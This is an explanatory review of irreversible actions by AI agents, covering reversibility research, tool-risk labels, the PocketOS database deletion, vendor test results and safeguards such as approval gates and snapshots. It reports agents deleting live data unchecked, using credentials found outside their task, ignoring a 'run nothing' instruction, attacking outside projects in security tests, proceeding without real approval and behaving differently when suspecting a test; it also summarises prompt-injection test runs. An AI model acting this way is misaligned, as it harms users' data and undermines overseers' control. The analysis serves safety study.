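An agent can also learn which actions can be undone by trying to return to where it started. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues train two policies, one to carry out the task and one to bring the agent back to the start. If the return policy earns a reward of 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its estimated value for an action is the estimated probability of getting back after it. When that estimate falls below a threshold, the agent drops the action and returns to the start.

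In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent's learning. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

These estimates can be wrong in situations the agent has not met, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several estimators and compare them. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and three estimators put the chance of getting back at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. An optimistic agent goes ahead, because it drops an action only if every estimate is below the threshold. A pessimistic agent drops the action, because one estimate below the threshold is enough.

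The method cannot prove that a state is irreversible. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible if the agent has failed to return from it after a set number of attempts, although a better policy might have succeeded. Early in training, the agent enters some states it cannot leave, and a person has to intervene. The storage agent could therefore train on copies of volumes but not on the company's only data.

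*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) uses the order of events in recorded experience to estimate whether a change can be undone, without deliberate attempts to return to an earlier state. The method trains a model to predict which of two moments in a recording came first. If a broken vase always appears after an intact one, the model can order the two with confidence, which suggests that the break is irreversible. If a door is open before it is closed about as often as after, the model can do no better than chance, which suggests that closing the door is reversible.

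The order of events also depends on what people chose to do. If a company's administrators always disconnect old volumes and later delete them, a recording of their work will contain no reconnections. A model trained on it would probably treat disconnection as irreversible, although any administrator could reconnect a volume in a minute.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for applying one threshold to every situation and for looking only at events within a fixed time window, which misses slower ways to undo an action. It replaces the ordering model with an estimate that the agent updates from experience, and adds a procedure for rolling back bad steps. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent learns to recognise irreversible states and asks for help when it seems to be in one. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a benchmark for learning without resets.

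### Labels for software tools

An agent that uses software tools usually has no model of the company's systems in which to count lost states, and cannot practise deletions until it learns which ones are permanent. But someone who knows a tool can write down what it does. In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated 17 November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi define five classes, shown here with examples for the storage agent:

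| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no effect | Listing the volumes |
| R1 | The agent can restore the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Deleting a volume when the agent may restore its snapshot |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Renting a disk that the company can return for a fee |
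| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting a volume that only an administrator can restore |
| R4 | Nothing can reverse or offset the effect | Deleting the only copy, or publishing its contents |

The same tool call, deleting a volume, appears in three of these classes. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each tool by its broadest effect and use rules to lower the class for particular arguments. An agent can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state, but it must confirm that the copy exists before it makes the call. Unknown tools count as R4. By default, the software requests approval for R2 and above.

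Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It lists 333 of them as having no effect. Of the other 203, it puts 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

The protocol already lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their classes and found that 118, about a quarter, differed from the registry's. The hints gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had hints marking them as read-only. For 61 tools, the disagreement changed whether the agent would need approval. Some mismatches were inevitable because the hints cannot describe a compensable action.

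The registry's labels are drafts, so these mismatches do not show which label is right. Sufi reviewed 150 of the registry's labels and classified 148 of the tools. His class matched the registry's for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, but he rated only two tools R1. The review was not an independent check, because he is a coauthor and, for 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI system's proposals in batches. Still, the review suggests that the classes leave room for interpretation, especially about whether the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.

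### Would the labels have stopped attacks?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 of those. Their software would have held all 29 actions for approval, while a simple rule that holds every action that writes data would have held 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

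All 11 additional actions involved fetching web pages. Fetching a page looks like reading, but the address the agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Once the agent has read some data, the software holds any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web pages as ordinary reads, the software held only 18 of the 29 actions and asked for approval 1,891 times, almost the same as the simple rule. The advantage therefore came from treating web requests as possible leaks, and the finer classes added little in this test.

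The test also used recordings, so no agent responded to a refusal and no person decided whether to approve an action. In live use, an agent might find another way to cause the same harm, and a person might approve the attacker's action.

### Testing the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether the recovery procedures behind some of their labels worked. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy had erased a second writer's later work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's paragraph in all four versions of the test. When the agent and the other writer had edited the same line, the merge procedure changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

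Git is a program that records successive versions of files. The registry puts saving a new version in R1 because a standard command undoes it. In their tests, the command worked in ordinary cases. But if a contributor had saved another version after the agent's, the command removed the contributor's version from the history and left the agent's in place. If the agent saved while Git was merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the record that the merge was unfinished.

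In a database test, the agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the user's row. A check that only compares the database before the action and after the undo would report a perfect recovery. For changes to existing rows, a safer procedure reversed the agent's change only if the row still held the value the agent had written. It reversed the change when someone had edited a different row, and did nothing when someone had edited the same one.

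None of these tests involved two people writing at the same moment, but they show that an R1 label may be accurate only until someone else builds on the change.

### Searching for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of actions that could reverse a proposed call before allowing it. A person first lists each tool's possible inverses and gives each one a trust weight. For each proposed call, the system searches this list, checks the conditions against the current data, and scores each step of the recovery from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores its full trust weight. A compensating action scores its trust weight multiplied by 1 minus the share lost. Irreversible effects score 0.

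For example, suppose the storage agent wants to rent a disk that the company can return for a fee. If the trust weight is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The system blocks calls that score below 0.80, so it allows the rental. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and the system would block it. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a ten-step recovery can score as high as a one-step recovery, even though more steps could fail.

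Kang and colleagues tested six language models as customer-service agents in three simulated businesses. The table gives the average task reward without and with the system:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
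| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

The system raised the reward in eight of the 18 cases. In the airline tasks, it helped the four weaker agents and hurt the two stronger ones. In retail, it lowered the reward for every agent except Llama. The retail calls it blocked most often were returns and exchanges, which customers may well have wanted even though they are irreversible.

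Even the airline gains may have nothing to do with the search. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses as recoveries. The airline list contains none, so the system blocked nearly every call that would have changed data. Qwen3-8B's reward rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 it gained with the full system. Blocking nearly every change seems to have worked as well as searching for ways to undo them, probably because this agent's changes were so often wrong. The reward measures completed tasks, not prevented harm. The system never carries out the recoveries it finds, so nobody knows how often they would work.

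### Does the agent act on the label?

Without a separate system to enforce them, labels can guide an agent only if the model takes them into account. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested this with simulated office tools, each labelled as a pure calculation, a read, a correctable write or a destructive action, such as sending an email. They instructed the agent to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action.

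Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training on correct examples, it made none. Kovalenko and Redchych then gave it tools for an online shop that it had not seen in training. In 547 tasks, the original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls and the trained model made 24, although the trained model completed more tasks. It seems to have learned to ask for confirmation before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Three other small models also made more such calls in the shop after training.

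The model had not seen the labels during this training. When Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the tool descriptions and renamed some tools, the number of unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19. The study tested no model above four billion parameters, so larger models may use labels better. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that hints are common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

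### Why a careful label can still be wrong

An action may also reveal information that undoing it cannot take back. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to outsiders in R4, but ignore notifications that a tool sends as a side effect, so moving a meeting can count as easy to reverse even if the calendar has already emailed the invitees. They say some of the review's disagreements came from such assumptions about who might see a change.

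Hidden links between systems cause a similar problem. A snapshot can restore the storage agent's deleted volume, but last month's bills will still be late. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a saved copy of a file cannot justify a lower class for payments or for other programs that the change triggers. But their software does not look for such programs, so whoever writes the label has to know about them. The snapshot may also be stored on the same disk as the volume, in which case one deletion could remove both.

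Recovery may also have a deadline. If the company keeps snapshots for seven days, the deletion is reversible on the 3rd of the month but irreversible from the 10th. The billing program's failure appears on the 30th, after the snapshot is gone. When harm appears late, labeling an action "reversible" is useful only if the company can still restore the earlier state at that point.

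## How often do deployed agents take irreversible actions, and what has gone wrong?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives one estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its public programming interface (API). Claude read each call, along with the instructions and conversation before it, and judged whether the action could be undone. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

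At this average rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day takes 8 irreversible actions a day, or about 2,900 a year. If one in 1,000 of those actions seriously harmed the company, such harm would occur about once every 125 days.

Most agents' rates differ from this average, though. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering. If 0.1% of those were irreversible, the rate for all the other calls would have to be about 1.5% to produce the overall average. An agent that answers customers' emails could have a much higher rate than either.

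The share of calls that are irreversible is also a poor guide to the share of tasks that include an irreversible action. A rate of 0.8% is one call in 125. If every task took 125 calls, Anthropic would find this rate whether every task ended with a single irreversible action or one task in 125 consisted entirely of irreversible actions and the rest contained none. Anthropic could not link separate API calls into sessions, so it could not tell these cases apart.

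Claude could also misjudge a call, because it saw the conversation but not the customer's systems. For example, a deletion is reversible if the customer has a usable backup, but Claude may not have known about the backup. Even a low error rate matters because irreversible calls are rare. If Claude wrongly marked 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8%. Some of the calls may also have had no real effect, since Anthropic could not tell simulated actions from real ones.

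In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21% of the tools can have effects that nobody can reverse or offset. This is compatible with a 0.8% rate of irreversible actions, because an agent may read a hundred files before it sends one message.

Anthropic also estimated that at most 73% of the calls involved a person in some way. In Claude Code, its coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting the agent can stop a long series of mistakes but may come too late to prevent a deletion.

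### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

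The agent sent a single request with the volume's identification number. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, without requiring confirmation. The backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. According to Crane, all this took nine seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events, confirming the request, the token on the customer's computer and the lack of any undo. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that nobody could limit what a Railway token could do, replying that Railway offered narrower tokens, including some for a single project. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave access to the whole account.

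Abdelwahab also explains that customers could restore a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through Railway's dashboard, but deletion through the API was immediate and irreversible.

### What PocketOS got back

Reports disagree about what PocketOS lost, mostly because they describe different days. When Crane wrote his post on Saturday 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane was helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes this stage, reporting months of lost data and a 30-hour outage. That outage figure probably comes from Crane's post, which covers the first 30 hours and was written before the recovery.

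On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He explains that the request had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. No outsider seems to have checked that the recovery was complete. According to the best-supported account, PocketOS had an old copy within about a day and its recent data within about three. In the meantime, customers arrived to collect vehicles from car rental companies that had no record of who they were.

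PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) after deleting the wrong volume with the same API command. Two volumes were attached in the same place, which stopped the database from starting, and the customer deleted the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer does not mention an agent, so this may have been a human mistake. Like the storage agent, the customer had to choose which of two similar volumes to delete.

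By the definition at the start, the PocketOS deletion was irreversible as far as anyone at the company could tell, because neither the agent nor Crane could restore the volume. Railway could, but Crane learned this only three days later. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was R3, where recovery depends on someone else, although it looked like R4 when it happened.

### What the agent could have checked

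Nearly everything the agent needed to know was already a fact when it sent the request:

| Unknown fact | How the agent could have found out |
|---|---|
| Whether the volume held live data | Look up which services and environments used it |
| Whether anyone could undo the deletion | Read Railway's API documentation, which warned that it was permanent |
| Whether the backups would survive | Read Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes them |
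| Whether Crane wanted the volume deleted | Ask him |

The off-site copies were harder to discover, since even Crane did not know they could save him. But knowing about them would only have made the deletion look safer.

Crane mentions no deadline, so a check would probably have delayed a routine task by a few minutes. With the payoffs from the storage example, the agent would have needed to be more than 99.9% sure that the volume was disposable to justify deleting it without a check. Even with that much confidence, it would have been deleting something nobody had asked it to delete.

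When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote what he calls a confession, saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This explanation is plausible, but the agent's answer is not evidence for it. A language model writes such an answer from the conversation so far, which by then included the request, its result and Crane's question. It could have written the same words whatever process had led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

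The text quotes a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", which Crane says is consistent with Cursor's instructions and his own. It treats the deletion of the cloud volume as a breach of that rule, but deleting a volume is not a git command, so an agent could have followed the rule as quoted and still deleted the volume.

Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the nine seconds. Railway could see the request, but not what happened on his computer beforehand. The many press reports add little because they largely repeat his post.

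### Other reported losses

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects users' reports about GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, reported that the model deleted nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. Bruno Lemos, a developer, reported losing a live database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" he had not requested. (Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and some erase data as they run.) Each case rests on the user's own report.

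Crane describes an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands, deleting files and stopping programs. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to prevent this. Git was recording versions of the deleted files, so the user could normally have restored the last recorded version and lost only later edits.

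In the PocketOS case and the reports about Sol, the mistake seems to have been about which data the action would affect. Shumer's agent needed information about which files he wanted to keep, and Lemos's needed information about which database the tests would affect. These were facts about the present that a check could have revealed. None of the reports describes a loss that appeared weeks later, as the failed bills would in the storage example. Such losses may be rare, or people may not connect them to an agent's action a month earlier.

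Vaughan points out that every reported Sol deletion happened in full-access mode, which doesn't ask for approval or use a sandbox, a restricted area that the agent's commands cannot reach beyond. The restrictions in the other modes may have prevented deletions, or most people who give the agent large cleanup jobs may have switched them off. Telling which explanation is right would require data on how many people use each mode and for what.

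### Why incident counts cannot give a rate

Calculating a rate of harm requires both the number of harmful actions and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Ten reported losses could come from ten thousand deletions or ten million, and no public count covers agents' deletions across all companies. Anthropic's 0.8% estimates only the share of its own customers' calls that are irreversible, not how many of those calls do harm.

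The number of harmful actions is also unknown. Someone with a large following who loses a whole database is likely to post about it, but a company that loses a folder may not notice or may prefer to keep quiet. The press mostly covers the most striking cases. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as an incident based on press reports, even though Railway recovered the data. The customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier may have lost more, but that case does not belong in the database if no agent was involved.

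Even a complete count of incidents could mislead about whether agents are getting safer. If agents make ten times as many deletions and the share that go wrong halves, incidents still rise fivefold.

### Tests of coding agents

In a controlled test, researchers know how many chances the agent had to do harm. OpenAI ran such a test on the models behind Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that these models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made during the task. For example, an agent told to "reset the branch" may discard the user's unsaved work along with its own.

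During training, OpenAI therefore had another model play the user and make conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. It then tested whether the agent preserved the user's changes and avoided destructive actions. Scores on this test, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.70, 0.75 and then 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next model. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool for the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OwnYourAI, a website that summarises the card, gives the model a score of 0.88, and its figures for the earlier models match OpenAI's. If the score is the share of tests passed, the first version failed 34% of them and the latest failed 12%. The evaluation concentrates on situations that lead to destructive actions,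 so these are not failure rates for ordinary work.

### Tests of office work

A broader test appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The agents worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management programs. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often the agents produced various unwanted outcomes:

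| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

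The rate for transactions is higher than the overall rate in three of the four columns, so OpenAI must have calculated the two rows from different sets of tasks.

Astra had no problem left with destructive actions, but with the policy, which is the default for users, it still leaked data in 4.5% of the relevant tests, about as often as without the policy. Leaked data and sent messages are often harder to take back than a deletion, because a backup can't undo what the recipient has learned. A payment can at least sometimes be refunded.

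A result of 0.0% also doesn't rule out failures. If an agent has no failures in 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The result may not carry over to other kinds of work either. Sol also scored 0.0% for destructive actions with the policy, yet Shumer and Lemos blamed it for their losses. The tests took place in a simulated office, while Shumer and Lemos were using Sol as a coding agent with full access to their computers.

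### Replaying real tasks

To get closer to everyday conditions, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given Codex. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had a model regenerate it, while another model simulated the tools' replies. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

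Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, about one in 740 tasks. Astra received 34, about one in 1,600. At Astra's rate, a company running 1,000 such tasks a day would see a flag every day or two. Many of these flags would not involve a permanent loss, because level 3 also includes disabling monitoring systems and evading security controls.

In one flagged case, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking the user, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages. The agent at PocketOS had also used a token it found elsewhere. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

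The replay has its own weaknesses. A judging model compared each replayed task with the original and mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model may behave better when it reasons that it is being tested. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags. But the tasks came from a single company, whose employees know these systems unusually well.

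Longer assignments give an agent more chances to overstep. OpenAI tested this with "dots", agents built on Astra that keep working across many tasks. It gave them a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and often changed their permissions without telling them. Moderate violations, such as an edit to a shared document that went beyond the task, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. No run included a severe violation. The increase is roughly consistent with each extra task adding a similar risk, so a low risk per task can add up to a considerable one for an agent that runs for weeks.

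### A test from outside the company

Independent evidence on the strongest models is harder to find. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The institute wanted to see whether the agent would attack software projects outside the challenge, for instance by contributing malicious code to them. In a real attack, other people might install the code before anyone could withdraw it.

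According to OpenAI's card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Stating clearly what is forbidden therefore helped a great deal, although the PocketOS case shows how easily a rule can fail to cover the action that matters.

In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the whole environment might be simulated, which it was. The institute does not know how much this affected the agent's behaviour, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

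## Which safeguards suit irreversible actions in deployment?

A company that deploys an agent can have a person approve its irreversible actions, arrange a way to undo them, take away the agent's ability to perform them, or cap how many it performs. These safeguards fail in different ways, so the best choice depends on the action, and adding a second safeguard can leave the company worse off.

### Asking before acting

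An approval gate holds an action until a person or another system allows it. For an irreversible action, this may be the last chance to prevent a mistake. Even instructing the agent to ask for confirmation can help. In OpenAI's office tests, a confirmation policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes.

Suppose a person reviews every deletion the storage agent proposes. Each review costs 1 point, and the reviewer stops a share $c$ of the deletions that would destroy live data. If the reviewer never blocks a harmless deletion, the expected value is

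$$0.995\times10-0.005\times1{,}000\,(1-c)-1=3.95+5c.$$

Deleting without a review is worth 4.95. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors raises this to 7.95. One who catches only 10% lowers it to 4.45, so the company would do better without the review. The break-even catch rate is 20%, which is the cost of the review (1) divided by the expected loss it could prevent (5). If only one volume in 1,000 were live, the expected loss would be 1, and the reviewer would have to catch every error to break even.

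Reviewers also block some harmless deletions, which forgoes 10 points each time. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors is no longer worth having if they block more than about 30% of the harmless deletions. A reviewer who refuses every request catches every error, but the expected value is then −1.

People will probably catch a smaller share of bad actions as approval requests multiply, because those who have approved a hundred routine requests tend to stop reading them. The evidence for this approval fatigue among users of agents is indirect. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving each action about twice as often as new users. Fatigue would explain this, but experienced users may also have learned when they can trust the agent.

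Another reason to expect fatigue is the number of routine requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's test on recorded runs, the software would have made about 66 routine requests for each harmful action it held, even though attackers had targeted nearly half of the runs. Attacks are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would almost always be right.

Anthropic found that, on average, 0.8% of an agent's tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need 8 approvals if only irreversible calls required them, and 1,000 if every call did. If a reviewer caught 80% of errors when checking 8 calls but 10% when checking 1,000, requiring approval for every call would let through more irreversible mistakes.

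The gate should also be part of the software around the agent, so that it doesn't depend on the agent to wait. In the UK government's security tests, GPT-6 Astra usually asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

### When several agents share one person

An agent can sometimes find a missing fact itself instead of asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that can send questions to the same person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. In each period, an agent can search for the missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits.

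Suppose the storage agent needs to know which team owns a volume. There is a 50% chance that the answer is in the company's records, and if it is, one search will find it. The search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1, sending a question costs 1, and answering it costs another 1. The person is available in half of the periods. If the agent asks and then finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question. With these numbers, which come from one of the paper's examples, the average total costs are:

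| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| The agent has one period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

When an agent has other useful work, asking a person before searching is slightly better overall, because the agent can work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from that work. This holds even though asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A company therefore shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

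The best order for the person's answers also depends on who else is waiting. In another example, task A is urgent but its agent can probably find the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably can't. With only these two waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third agent arrives with a question that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records and the person can then take the third question. No score calculated from each task alone can give the right order in both cases.

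Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, their method's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask.

The model covers requests for missing facts and assumes that the person always answers correctly, even when tired, so it cannot predict approval fatigue. This limitation matters more for an approval gate, because review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough errors.

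### Checking a memory before relying on it

Some agents keep notes between sessions, and a note may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that whether an agent should check a note depends on the action as well as the note. An agent might use a two-month-old address to post routine documents, but confirm it before sending something valuable.

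For the storage agent, suppose an old note describes the volume as a stale copy and has a 10% chance of being wrong. Keeping a stale volume or a live one incurs a loss of 10, the benefit the agent gives up. A check costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The best decision then depends on the loss from deleting live data:

| Loss if the volume is live | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about 31 | Delete without checking |
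| Between about 31 and 720 | Check, and delete only if the check supports the note |
| Above 720 | Keep without checking |

In the last row, the check doesn't help even though the possible loss is largest, because the agent would keep the volume whatever the check showed. Even if the check supports the note, there is still a 1.2% chance that the volume is live. With a loss of 1,000, deletion then has an expected loss of about 12, more than the 10 from keeping the volume. A more reliable check could change this, as could a way to restore the data.

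Wang and colleagues built a gate that estimates whether each of an agent's notes is wrong and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulation of everyday tools such as messaging and phone settings, after secretly changing some of the facts in the agent's notes. Agents that always went ahead took a harmful action in 66.7% of cases, and agents that ran every check did so in 23.7%. Agents using the gate took no harmful actions and spent 38% less on checks than agents that ran every check.

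However, an action approved by the gate went ahead in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% when the agent ran every check. The gate also covered only errors in the facts behind an action. When the researchers included errors in the agent's plan, 7% of runs still caused harm. Their simulations did not count delayed effects, so the results don't show whether such a gate would prevent the billing program's failure at the end of the month.

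### Making the action reversible

A company can also change the action so that a mistake does less damage. It can take a snapshot, a copy of the current state, before the agent deletes anything. It can delay deletion, so that a volume disappears from view at once but its data stays on the disk for a month. Staged execution puts the irreversible step last. For example, an email might wait in an outbox for ten minutes so that the sender can cancel it. For payments and bookings, the company can prepare compensating transactions, such as refunds and cancellations.

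Undoing a mistake does not require anyone to recognise it beforehand, which is the main advantage over asking. The storage agent can compare the two approaches directly. Suppose a snapshot costs 1, including cheap storage for a limited time, and that restoring a live volume from it reduces the loss from 1,000 to 20, the harm from the outage. The expected values are:

| Safeguard | Expected value |
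|---|---|
| None | 4.95 |
| Review that catches 80% of errors | 7.95 |
| Snapshot that always works | 8.85 |
| Snapshot that works 90% of the time | 8.36 |
| Review and the 90% snapshot together | 7.83 |

The snapshot is better than the review if the snapshot works at least about 82% of the time. Using both is worse than using the snapshot alone, because the snapshot has already reduced the expected loss from 5 points to about 0.6, which is less than the 1 point lost by doing a review. A company that can restore its data reliably should reserve reviews for actions it cannot undo, such as sending confidential files.

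Making actions reversible does not help if recovery fails or if the harm becomes visible only after the recovery period ends. It also does little once information has leaked, although an outbox delay gives someone time to stop a message.

For tasks with many steps, software engineers often use a pattern called a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Each step has its own compensating step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then cannot get a visa, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, and pays any fees.

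Zhai and colleagues apply this idea to users who change their instructions while an agent is working. To the reversible, compensable and irreversible classes they add a fourth, for actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. They then state a cost principle for an action that conflicts with the new instructions:

| Class of the earlier action | What the change of instructions costs |
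|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Nothing |
| Reversible | The cost of the exact inverse, usually small |
| Compensable | An unavoidable cost of compensation |
| Irreversible | The agent cannot fully meet the new instructions |

The proof is only a few sentences long because each row follows directly from the definition of its class, but the principle is a useful reminder that a more capable model cannot unsend an email. A better planner can still put the irreversible steps last, when the user is less likely to change the instructions, as Zhai and colleagues themselves recommend. Their claim that these costs are properties of the available actions and not of the algorithm is therefore true only after the agent has acted.

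They also claim that the share of an agent's calls that cause unavoidable loss is at least the share of its tools that are compensable or irreversible. This does not follow, because agents use some tools far more than others. Three of an agent's four tools might send messages, but if it reads a hundred files for every message it sends, only about 1% of its calls cause such a loss.

Their algorithm looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It goes back to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for the steps after that point, and makes a new plan. As published, it undoes steps from first to last, whereas sagas normally undo them from last to first. The saga order is safer when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that created a folder and then a file in it has to delete the file before the folder.

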